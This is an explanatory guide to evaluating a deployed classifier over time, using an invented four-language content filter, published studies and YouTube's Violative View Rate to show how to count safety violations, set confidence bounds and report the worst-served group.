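# How to Evaluate a Deployed Classifier over Time: Counting Safety Violations and Reporting the Worst-Served Group

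## Why a classifier in use has to be measured over time and by group

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a content filter blocks a message or lets it through, and a diagnostic model classifies an image of a tissue slide as "tumour" or "no tumour". Before release, developers usually test a classifier on inputs for which people have already settled the right answer, called the label. After release, the classifier receives a time-ordered sequence of inputs, called a stream, and most of these have no label. The stream also changes, and the classifier may serve some of the people who depend on it much worse than others.

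Continuing evaluation means measuring the classifier on that stream for as long as it stays in use. The most important quantities to measure are the number of safety violations, which are events defined as unsafe by a rule written in advance, and the classifier's performance for the group it serves worst. Planned evaluation of this kind seems rare, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

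### Two kinds of error

A content filter's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Its false block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Making a given filter stricter usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false block rate, and a filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but be unusable.

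In an invented example, a filter screens 1,000,000 messages a week in four languages. Language A accounts for 70% of the messages, B 20%, C 8% and D 2%. A safety violation is a harmful message that the filter lets through, and the violation rate is the number of violations divided by all messages screened in the same period and group. The operator has decided in advance that a violation rate above 1% in any language requires action. People can review 2,000 messages a week.

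Suppose that in an ordinary week 20,000 of the million messages are harmful, and the filter lets 5,000 of them through. The miss rate is then 25% and the violation rate 0.5%. If the filter also blocks 9,800 of the 980,000 harmless messages, its false block rate is 1%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98.5%, only half a percentage point higher than that of a filter that lets everything through.

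### What an average hides

The filter's violation rate for the week is 0.5%, half its limit, but the rate differs between languages, and the year includes four bad weeks.

| Traffic counted | Messages screened | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, language A | 700,000 | 2,800 | 0.40% |
| One week, language B | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.50% |
| One week, language C | 80,000 | 600 | 0.75% |
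| One week, language D | 20,000 | 600 | 3.00% |
| **One week, all languages** | **1,000,000** | **5,000** | **0.50%** |
| 48 ordinary weeks, all languages | 48,000,000 | 240,000 | 0.50% |
| 4 bad weeks, all languages | 4,000,000 | 120,000 | 3.00% |
| **Whole year, all languages** | **52,000,000** | **360,000** | **0.69%** |

The violation rate in language D is three times the limit, but if the rates in the other three languages stayed the same, D's rate would have to reach 28% before the overall rate reached 1%. The four bad weeks produce a third of the year's violations, yet the yearly rate is still well under the limit. A short failure in a small group barely changes the yearly rate. Four weeks at 5% in language D produce 4,000 violations, less than 0.01% of the year's traffic.

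Real classifiers have gaps of this size. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with the kinds of changes that classifiers meet in use. One of them, which is close to the invented filter's task, contains about 450,000 online comments that crowdworkers rated as toxic or not. A model trained in the standard way classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly. Koh and colleagues also measured its accuracy in 16 groups, made up of the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight demographic identities. Accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%. On toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, it was 57.4%, so the model missed about 43% of them.

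A classifier's accuracy can change over time. In *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022), Shankar, Herman and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict whether a rider would tip, then scored it on rides from 1 February onwards. Accuracy fell sharply in the spring, around the start of the pandemic. The fall is clear when accuracy is computed over a 7-day window (the most recent 7 days of the stream), but it barely shows in the running average since 1 February.

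The satellite image results in *WILDS* are more worrying, because the model's score fell much further over time in one region than it did on average. The model was trained to recognise land use from images taken before 2013. On other images from the same years, it scored 59.7% on average and 58.3% in its worst region. On images from 2016 onwards, the average fell to 53.0% and the worst region, Africa, scored 32.3%. Africa had scored 69.1% on the older images, well above the average, so a check by region before release would have shown it to be one of the safest places to use the model. A model that had some recent images in its training data reached 48.6% in its worst region, so the drop was not simply due to the newer images being harder.

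### Harmful and harmless shifts

The taxi riders and the satellite images are both cases of distribution shift, a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to true labels. Textbooks distinguish three pure forms, and Dolin and colleagues give medical examples of each. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see a different mix of patients. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the inputs within each class look the same as before, with seasonal flu as the usual example. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, perhaps because a new guideline has redefined the diagnosis.

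Real shifts are rarely so pure. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that a flu season can change how common a disease is and also, through mutations and partly effective vaccines, what its symptoms look like. They argue that for raising alarms the useful distinction is a different one, between shifts that harm the model's performance and shifts that don't. The user picks a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The model's risk is its expected loss. A shift is harmful if

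risk in use > risk on the original data + tolerance,

with the tolerance fixed beforehand. Any other shift is benign, including one that makes the model better. An absolute threshold can replace the right-hand side, and the filter's 1% limit is a threshold of that kind.

A shift can be large and still benign. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes are well separated, so a model that separated them before the shift still does. In an example with real data, Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written up to 2013. It scored 75.0% on those reviews and 76.0% on reviews from the next five years.

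Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on what one measures. Suppose the harmful messages reaching the filter double to 40,000 a week and the filter still misses a quarter of them. The miss rate has not changed, but violations have doubled to 10,000 and the violation rate is now exactly 1%. The choice of group also matters, because a shift can be harmless on average but very harmful in language D. *KAISEN* (2026), a work on auditing clinical risk models, warns that shift can worsen fairness between groups while overall performance looks stable, and adds that most of the audit literature still evaluates a model at one fixed point in time.

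Labels are expensive, but the newest evidence suggests that harmful shifts are hard to tell from harmless ones using the inputs alone. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors that need no labels from the new data on 14 dataset shifts. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning they lowered the model's accuracy by more than about 4.8 points, and the other seven were not. On one of the harmless shifts, in a set of census records, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors flagged it practically every time. A standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution did well on most of the harmful shifts, but it also flagged five of the seven harmless ones every time.

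The detector that Nguyen and colleagues propose strikes a better balance but still alarms on several harmless shifts. They explain why this should be expected of any monitor that uses only the inputs. When only the inputs shift, the loss of accuracy depends on how much traffic moves onto inputs that the model gets wrong, and without labels nobody can be sure which inputs those are. Their 4.8-point line between harmful and benign shifts also deserves some suspicion, because it comes from a statistical bound for a sample of 1,280 inputs and not from a judgement about what users can tolerate. Two of the "benign" shifts lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, which a hospital might not consider harmless.

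### Where the two measurements come from

Scoring a model in time order developed in research on data streams, where the standard method is test-then-train, which uses each new input first to test the model and then to help train it. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call it the most common strategy in practice. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) credits work by Gama and colleagues in 2009 and 2013 for the advice to give older results progressively less weight in the score.

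Worst-group accuracy has a separate history, in work on group shifts, where the mix of groups in use differs from the mix in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, wanted models that would hold up under any mix. Expected loss under a mix is a weighted average of the losses in the groups, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest member. The worst possible mix therefore consists entirely of the worst group, and the quantity to keep down is

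worst-group risk = the largest, over all groups, of the expected loss within the group.

Experiments on two image datasets showed why worst-group accuracy should be reported. The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard model was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate in the worst group. On a task of telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Both models had classified at least 99.9% of their training images correctly even in the worst group, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. *WILDS* later included worst-group scores in a widely available benchmark.

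A low worst-group risk protects against changes in each group's share of the traffic, but not against changes in the inputs within a group, as appears to have happened with the African satellite images. The risk therefore has to be measured repeatedly while the classifier is in use.

Both strands are now established, and current work combines them. For instance, in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) run models on streams whose labels arrive late, and report both the number of safety violations and the lowest worst-group accuracy over the run.

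### The order of the work

The violation rates in the table are true values, and the filter's operator never sees them. What the operator has is 2,000 reviews a week, enough for 0.2% of the traffic. If reviewers drew messages at random from the whole stream, about 1,400 would be in language A and only 40 in language D. At a true rate of 1% in D, those 40 messages would contain no violation at all in about two weeks out of three. Even at the table's 3%, three weeks in ten would come up empty. Much of the difficulty of continuing evaluation lies in that small number, and a protocol for the filter has to deal with it at nearly every step:

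1. Define a safety violation in writing, and decide how to count it.
2. Choose the groups, and the measure that determines which one is worst.
3. Score the stream in time order, over windows short enough to catch a bad month.
4. Draw an audit sample, which means inputs picked by a known random rule, and get trusted labels for it.
5. Decide when a violation rate has really risen past its limit, using tests that stay valid however often people look at the numbers.
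6. Set the alarms for all the groups together, since every extra group is another chance of a false alarm, one that goes off although the rate has not passed its limit.
7. Report violations and worst-group performance side by side.
8. Try the whole protocol on streams with a known answer, to learn how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to notice real harm.

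## Defining a safety violation and counting it

A rule for counting safety violations has to settle which events count, what the unit of counting is, how severe each event is and who decides. It also needs a version number, because the rule will change. For the invented filter, the operator might write:

| Part of the rule | Version 1.0, in force from 1 January |
|---|---|
| Event | The filter lets through a message that the content policy prohibits. Spam doesn't count. |
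| Unit | One message. A message that breaks several policies counts once, but a hundred copies of a text count as a hundred messages. |
| Severity | Level 1: insults and slurs. Level 2: threats against a named person. Level 3: child abuse material or plans for an attack. The highest level that fits applies. |
| Who decides | Two reviewers who read the language, and a third if they disagree. Nobody who builds the filter takes part. |

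The rule should list its exceptions too. YouTube leaves up some videos that would otherwise break its rules because they have educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) gives the example of real violence in a documentary about war. A reviewer who didn't know about the exception would count that video as a violation.

An operator could truthfully publish very different violation rates depending on whether it counts messages or users. Suppose every user of the filtered service receives 100 messages a week, and violations occur at random in 0.5% of messages. About 39% of users then receive at least one violation in a week, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

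Who decides what counts as a violation matters most when the decision falls to the company being evaluated. Singapore's media regulator found 17 cases of terrorism content that local accounts had shared on TikTok in 2025. According to Singapore Law Watch's *TikTok X warned by IMDA*, users reported some of these to TikTok, which found no breach of its guidelines. A count based on TikTok's judgement would have left those cases out.

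It helps to check that reviewers can apply a rule before it goes live. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) describes a two-stage test. Its most experienced moderators try out the new guidelines first. If they reach a very high level of accuracy, hundreds of moderators with different backgrounds and languages try them too. The second stage is especially useful for an operator with four languages. If the reviewers for language D read "threat" more broadly than the reviewers for language A, the filter will look worse in D than it is.

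### Counts, rates and weights

With the rule fixed, the operator can still report several different numbers, each of which answers its own question.

| Measure | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Number of violations | How many cases are there to deal with? |
| Violation rate | Violations ÷ inputs screened | How likely is a given input to be a violation? |
| Rate per exposure | Views of violating items ÷ all views | How much of what people see is harmful? |
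| Severity-weighted count | Sum of violations × weight of their level | How much harm is there, if the weights are right? |
| Miss rate | Violations ÷ all harmful inputs | How good is the classifier at catching harm? |

The count and the rate can move in opposite directions. If a filter lets through 30 harmful messages out of 10,000 one month and 40 out of 20,000 the next, the count rises by a third while the rate falls from 0.3% to 0.2%. The people who deal with the consequences have more work, although any single message is less likely to be harmful.

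A raw count can also measure the wrong thing. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. This figure has no denominator and includes only the videos that YouTube caught, so it would rise if detection improved or if people uploaded many more violating videos.

Counting exposures takes into account how often people saw each violation. Google's risk report compares two videos that YouTube removes within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million. Each video adds one to a count of violating items or of removals within 24 hours. On a service where a message may reach one reader or a channel of 10,000, the rate per exposure is probably a better guide to harm, provided the operator can count readers reliably.

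Severity weights are harder to defend. Suppose the filter's 5,000 violations in one week consist of 4,900 at level 1, 95 at level 2 and 5 at level 3, and the next week's 4,510 consist of 4,400 at level 1, 90 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the weighted count rises from 6,350 to 7,300. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, it falls from 5,235 to 4,870. Data cannot determine which weights are right, because they express a judgement about how many insults are as bad as one plan for an attack. An operator who uses a weighted count should therefore fix the weights in the rule beforehand and publish the counts at each level beside it.

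### Violation rate and miss rate

When harmful traffic doubled in the earlier example, the violation rate doubled with it, because it depends on the traffic as well as on the classifier:

violation rate = share of inputs that are harmful × miss rate.

If 1% of messages are harmful and the filter misses 20% of those, the violation rate is 0.2%. If the share of harmful messages then triples, the violation rate rises to 0.6%, even though the filter still misses 20% of them. Users face three times as much harm, so the operator has to act, but blocking the accounts behind the surge could work better than retraining the filter.

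The violation rate can also fall while the filter gets worse, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the harmful share of traffic falls from 1% to 0.25% while the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The violation rate halves from 0.2% to 0.1%, which looks like progress, and the operator doesn't find out how much worse the filter has become until the harmful traffic returns.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between groups. Language D's violation rate of 3% could mean that 12% of its messages are harmful and the filter misses a quarter of them, as it does overall. It could also mean that 4% are harmful and the filter misses three quarters of them, which is three times its overall miss rate.

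Telling these cases apart takes more labels. To calculate the violation rate, reviewers need to find the harmful messages the filter let through, but for the miss rate they also need to know how many it blocked. A random sample of 2,000 messages from an ordinary week would contain about 40 harmful ones, of which the filter would have missed about 10. A miss rate of 25% estimated from 40 messages has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

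Companies often publish a percentage that can be mistaken for a catch rate. YouTube's 2021 post *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* gives 94% as the share of all violative content that automated flagging detects. Google's 2025 risk report, however, describes the corresponding figure, by then over 96%, as a share of the videos that YouTube removed. The 94% doesn't imply a miss rate of 6%, because a harmful video that nobody found is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

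### What zero violations can show

Severe violations are rare, and a sample will often contain none. Suppose reviewers check *n* messages drawn at random and find no violation. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

This approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no violations would occur less than 5% of the time.

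The same reasoning extends to samples in which reviewers do find violations. If they find *k* violations in *n* messages, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the violation rate at which a sample of *n* messages would have a 5% chance of containing *k* or fewer. The table shows this bound for a week's full random sample of 2,000 messages and for the 40 in language D.

| Violations found | Upper bound, 40 messages | Upper bound, 2,000 messages |
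|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.31% |

A week in which reviewers find no violations in language D is thus compatible with a violation rate seven times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that D's rate is below 1%, reviewers would need 299 messages in a row without a violation. Even if D's true rate were only 0.5%, they would see such a run less than a quarter of the time.

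These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only 80%, the bound after a clean sample rises to about 3/(0.8*n). The bounds also assume a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance, so they don't apply if an operator checks every week and publishes the first clean result.

Rates give almost no useful warning of the worst events. Suppose one message in a million is a level 3 violation, which for this filter means one a week. Ruling out a higher rate would take about three million reviews that find no level 3 violation, or 29 years at 2,000 reviews a week. The operator therefore has to examine every known level 3 case to learn why the filter let the message through, who saw it, and whether similar messages got through the same way. One case may reveal a gap that would have let through hundreds of later messages.

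Regulators already treat such events case by case. Singapore's regulator counted 73 cases of child sexual exploitation and abuse material on X in 2025 that involved users in Singapore, up from 33 the year before, and warned the company. Those 73 cases would be a negligible share of everything on X. The rise might reflect more material or a more thorough search, but each case called for action either way. Cases that come from user reports or targeted searches belong in a separate incident log. Adding them to the random sample would make the estimated rate unreliable, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be found.

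### YouTube's Violative View Rate

YouTube publishes a violation rate per exposure, the Violative View Rate (VVR), which is the estimated percentage of views that go to videos that break its Community Guidelines. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the VVR excludes spam and livestreams, but includes livestreams once they have become ordinary videos.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube samples views. A classifier scores videos for the risk that they break the rules. YouTube sorts views into five strata, four for ranges of the score and one for videos without a score, and draws thousands of views a day at random from within the strata. Human reviewers then judge the videos. YouTube reviews a disproportionately large share of views from the riskier strata and corrects for this by weighting each stratum by its share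 of all views. It resets the sample sizes every day using the rates from the previous 90 days.

In Barnett's worked example, with 4,000 reviews a day and a true rate of 0.20%, the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. The 95% margin for a single day is therefore about 0.11 points, more than half the rate. Averaging 91 such days shrinks the margin to about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published for early 2021. YouTube therefore needs a long window to get a precise figure, even with a daily budget twice the filter's weekly budget.

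The quarterly intervals in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* show a large fall:

| Quarter | VVR, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| Q4 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| Q4 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Q2 2021 | 0.19–0.21% |
| Q3 2021 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.12–0.13% |
| Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

Google's risk report of December 2025 puts the violative view rate (VVR) at around 0.1% of views. YouTube's 2021 post attributes the early part of the decline largely to machine learning. That may well be right, but the VVR can't establish it, because the rate would also fall if there were fewer harmful uploads.

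The intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. They cover sampling error but, as Google acknowledges in its FAQs, not errors by the reviewers. The published rate is so low that if reviewers wrongly judged one harmless view in a thousand to be a violation, they would add about 0.1 percentage points and roughly double it.

Google commissioned and paid for the outside review by Barnett, a statistician at MIT. He called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and found that using nine strata instead of five improved precision by only about 4%. He suggested that YouTube consider averaging over 30 days instead of 90 when it sets its sample sizes, in case rates change quickly. His review did not cover the quality of the reviewers' decisions or the details of the classifier, and he had no access to the underlying data or code. His conclusion also gives the VVR as about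 0.01%, but his own table has 0.18%. This is probably a slip, since 0.01% is the table's margin of error.

The review does not resolve an objection that the NZ Herald raised when YouTube launched the metric. YouTube itself decides which videos are violations, so the VVR could fall if the company applied that label to fewer videos, even if people watched the same things.

### When the rule changes

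The VVR moved in the other direction for a similar reason in late March 2025, when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling and some previously acceptable videos began to count as violations. Google's public log, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, records that this caused "a slight increase" in the rate. The log doesn't include the size of the increase or the rate under the old policy, so an outsider can't tell how much of any change around that time came from the new policy.

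The VVR halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, but the log has no entry for that year. Google says that it keeps improving its method and that the figures reflect the method in use at the time. The drop might therefore reflect a real improvement, a change in measurement, or both.

Redefining the unit being counted can also break a series. When YouTube changed how it counts views of its short videos in March 2025, Google noted that its transparency figures still used the old method. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reports that YouTube announced another change to its view counts in August 2026. The public counter now goes up after even a fraction of a second of viewing, according to *The truth about the change in YouTube view counts* (Weinstein, 2026). A violation rate that used such a counter as its denominator would fall if most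 of the added views were of harmless videos.

A rule change should appear as a break in the series, with separate lines for the old and new rules, each labeled with its version number, and an overlap period scored under both. Suppose the filter's operator adopts version 2.0, which also prohibits gambling promotions. For four weeks, reviewers judge the same 8,000 randomly drawn messages under both versions. They find 40 violations under version 1.0 (0.50%) and 52 under version 2.0 (0.65%), including all of the original 40.

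Using the same messages for both figures makes the comparison much more precise. Only the 12 messages whose status changed contribute to the difference, and the 95% interval for the new rule's effect is about 0.08 to 0.26 percentage points. If the two figures had come from separate samples of 8,000 messages, the interval would be about −0.09 to 0.39, and the operator couldn't be sure that the new rule had raised the rate.

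The overlap measures the effect only at the time of the change, so it doesn't justify multiplying all earlier figures by 1.3. Gambling promotions may have been rarer two years ago. If the operator has kept old samples, reviewers can rescore some of them under version 2.0. The effect may also shrink later. YouTube warns that the VVR can rise temporarily after a policy update, while its systems learn to catch the newly prohibited content.

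A figure that was wrong when published should be corrected, but a figure counted under an old rule is still correct for that rule and should stay as it was. After finding bugs in its reporting system, Google raised its count of comments removed in the third quarter of 2023 from about 843 million to 894 million, and its log shows the original and revised figures side by side.

The operator also has to reconsider the limit. Version 2.0 counts more messages as violations, so keeping the limit at 1% would tighten it without anyone having decided to.

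## Choosing the groups and measuring the worst one

When the filter's traffic is split into four languages, language D is well over the 1% limit. If the operator had instead compared language A with "all other languages", it would have found 2,200 violations in 300,000 messages, a rate of 0.73%, and no group over the limit. Because the choice of groups can decide whether a classifier passes, the operator should choose them before anyone sees results by group and record the choice in the same versioned document as the rule for violations.

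### Which groups to name

The choice of groups should start with who can be harmed. A harmful message that gets through hurts its recipient, so it makes sense to group violations by recipient, for instance by separating out messages sent to minors. False blocks are better grouped by sender, since the sender is the one hurt when a message is wrongly blocked.

Groups should also reflect differences in the traffic that could affect the classifier, such as language, message length, or public channels versus private chats. In medicine these differences are often technical. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) compared results by scanner, clinical site and image angle, as well as by age, race and breast density. One of their models caught a larger share of cancers at one site than at another, even though the second site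 supplied more of the training images.

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limit what an operator may record. The regulation generally forbids processing data about people's race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Grouping by content avoids some of this difficulty. In *WILDS*, the toxic-comment groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, so nobody needs to know who wrote it. But comments that mention a religion are a different group from its members, so a filter could handle those comments well while serving the members badly.

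Some evaluators guess people's groups from proxies such as names. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues warn in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) that this can put members of already marginalised groups at risk. Guessing also distorts the measured rates, even when the guesses are good. Suppose a language detector recognises every message in language D but also labels 7,000 of language A's messages, or 1%, as D. If those messages have a violation rate of 0.4%, adding them to D's 20,000 lowers D's measured rate from 3% to 2.3%. Weighting messages by the detector's probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that weighted error rates are biased whenever the probabilities are imperfect, and derives a plausible range for the bias, which evaluators can report.

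Inputs of unknown group should form a group of their own. Kundu and colleagues' larger dataset has an "Unknown" race category with 12,177 mammograms, more than it has for Asian patients. An operator that drops such inputs can miss a failure concentrated among them, for example in messages that mix two languages.

### Overlaps and minimum size

Groups can overlap. A message in language D that goes to a minor counts in both groups, so the groups' violations don't add up to the total. Combinations of attributes are worth checking because they can reveal problems that neither attribute shows alone. In Kundu and colleagues' data, the model found 68% of the suspicious mammograms overall but only 51% among white patients aged 80 or over, a problem that was not visible in the figure for white patients as a whole.

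Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. Herlihy and colleagues drew an evaluation set of 5,000 records from US hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It contained 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and 6 of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than 25 records.

The minimum group size should therefore be set for labels as well as traffic, and it depends on the measure. With 100 labels, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which may be good enough. But by the rule of three, 100 labels without a violation only show that the violation rate is below about 3%, which isn't enough to confirm that it meets a limit of 1%. The miss rate needs even more labels because it is calculated only from the positive cases. Kundu and colleagues had 384 mammograms from American Indian and Alaska Native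 patients, but only 19 were positive, too few for a reliable estimate.

The labels should also come from enough different people. Herlihy and colleagues analysed speech recognition errors on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, some combinations of race and gender appeared to have more errors than race and gender each explained. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the evidence for this disappeared. Similarly, the filter's operator learns less from a hundred messages sent by one account than from a hundred messages each sent by a different account.

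Evaluators often drop groups that are too small or merge them into "other", which hides the people a worst-group report is for. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that small groups may suffer harms that random evaluation rarely detects. It is better to keep these groups in the report, marked "too few labels to judge", and to use a longer window or sample them more heavily.

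Its interval should be exact, like the Clopper–Pearson bounds above. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of 0% to 0% whenever reviewers find no violations. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a paper on clinical models, used simulations to confirm that textbook intervals contain the true value too rarely in very small groups.

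### Worst by which measure?

Suppose the filter's ordinary week breaks down as follows, with the worst value in each column in bold. The totals match the earlier example.

| Language | Harmful messages | Miss rate | False block rate | Violation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,400 | 22.6% | 0.2% | 0.40% | 99.4% |
| B | 4,000 | 25.0% | **4.0%** | 0.50% | **95.6%** |
| C | 1,200 | **50.0%** | 0.5% | 0.75% | 98.8% |
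| D | 2,400 | 25.0% | 1.1% | **3.00%** | 96.0% |

Which language is worst served depends on the measure. People who read language D see the most harm, but only because 12% of its messages are harmful. The filter catches the same share of them as in B. The filter is weakest at catching harmful messages in language C, where it misses half of them. People who write in B have the most harmless messages blocked. B also has the lowest accuracy, because 98% of all messages are harmless, so most errors are false blocks.

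The worst-served group also depends on the metric in real models. Kundu and colleagues' own mammography model had its highest miss rate in patients aged 80 or over. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really were suspicious, was lowest at ages 70 to 79. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, was lowest in patients under 40. These results differ partly because precision tends to rise with the share of positive images, even if the model is no better at telling positives from negatives. That share was 28% in patients under 40 and 2.3% at ages 70 to 79.

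The operator should choose a measure based on the harm they want to limit. The filter's limit applies to the violation rate, so the worst group for safety should be the one with the highest violation rate. The operator should separately identify the group with the highest false block rate, because false blocks affect different people. The miss rate helps the operator find what needs fixing. Accuracy is a poor measure for a filter because it counts a blocked greeting and a missed threat as equally bad.

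*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that groups can differ in the best score any model could achieve, for instance because some patients' outcomes are harder to predict. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the classifier serves a group worse than it could. This makes a remedy harder to find, but people in the group are exposed to the errors whatever the cause.

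### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a classifier is exactly 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and reviewers label 100 inputs per group. Each observed accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so some groups will score above 90% and some below. The report then picks out the lowest. For *K* equally accurate groups with *n* labels each,

average lowest accuracy ≈ *p* − *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

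where *p* is the true accuracy and *c* depends on the number of groups. It is 1.03 for 4 groups, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 groups this gives 90 − 1.87 × 3 = 84.4%, and an exact binomial calculation gives 84.1%. The report would show a gap of about 6 points that doesn't exist, and if reviewers repeated the exercise with new labels, a different group would probably come last.

For violation rates, the highest estimate is misleading. If the true rate is 0.5% in all 20 groups and each group has 100 labels, there is an 85% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 2% or more, twice the filter's limit. Small groups make this worse because their estimates vary most, so they tend to rank both best and worst.

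Summaries of the differences between groups have the same flaw. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the ones in common use, such as the gap between the best and the worst group, and found that all of them exaggerate. For the variance between groups the size of the error is simple:

average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance averages 9 squared percentage points, as if accuracy differed between groups by about 3 points. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds the same amount of noise again, so Lum and colleagues subtract both amounts. On a standard dataset of incomes, the uncorrected summaries showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. Their correction is a good way to find out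 whether the groups differ at all, but it can't identify the worst one.

### Intervals, pooling and fresh data

The remedy that needs the weakest assumptions is to compute a confidence interval for every group, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain their true values. With 20 separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 64%. Raising each interval's confidence to 99.75% lowers that chance to about 5% but widens the margin of error from 6 points to 9. The intervals also give a range for the worst group's true accuracy, from the lowest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. If the lowest observed accuracy is 84%, this range is roughly 75% to 93%, which includes the true value of 90%. The method requires a random sample and trustworthy labels, but the groups don't have to be similar.

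Pooling gives narrower answers by assuming that they do. Each group's estimate moves towards a common value:

pooled estimate = *w* × the group's own estimate + (1 − *w*) × the common value,

*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

Here *t* is the standard deviation of the true values across groups and *s* is the standard error of the group's own estimate. If *t* and *s* are both 3 points, a group that scored 84% when the average is 90% gets a pooled estimate of 87%. With 900 labels instead of 100, *s* falls to about 1 point and the pooled estimate is 84.6%, close to the group's own score.

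Herlihy and colleagues' version suits overlapping groups. It predicts each group's score from its race, age and gender, with an extra term for each combination and a penalty that keeps most of these terms small unless the data support them. They tested it on repeated samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, so they could check the estimates against the full set. Pooled estimates were much more accurate than separate ones, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Their intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. However, the intervals for the miss rate were still too wide to show whether the groups differed.

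Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found similar gains on human-graded traffic from a deployed AI agent. They also caution that this kind of pooling assumes that each group's sampling error is roughly normal and that the model linking the groups is about right. Both assumptions matter most in the smallest groups.

Pooling can badly understate the violation rate for a small group such as language D. At a true rate of 3%, an estimate from 40 messages has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the operator assumes that true rates differ between languages by about 1 point and pools towards the overall rate of 0.5%, then *w* is only 0.12 and D's pooled estimate averages 0.8%. That estimate would usually be under the limit because D's own data gets so little weight. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found a related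 problem in school test data, where some groups had about two students per state. Ordinary pooling pulled the smallest groups towards the average and gave intervals that were too narrow. An operator who pools should publish each group's own interval alongside the pooled estimate, and shouldn't use the pooled figure alone to clear a small group.

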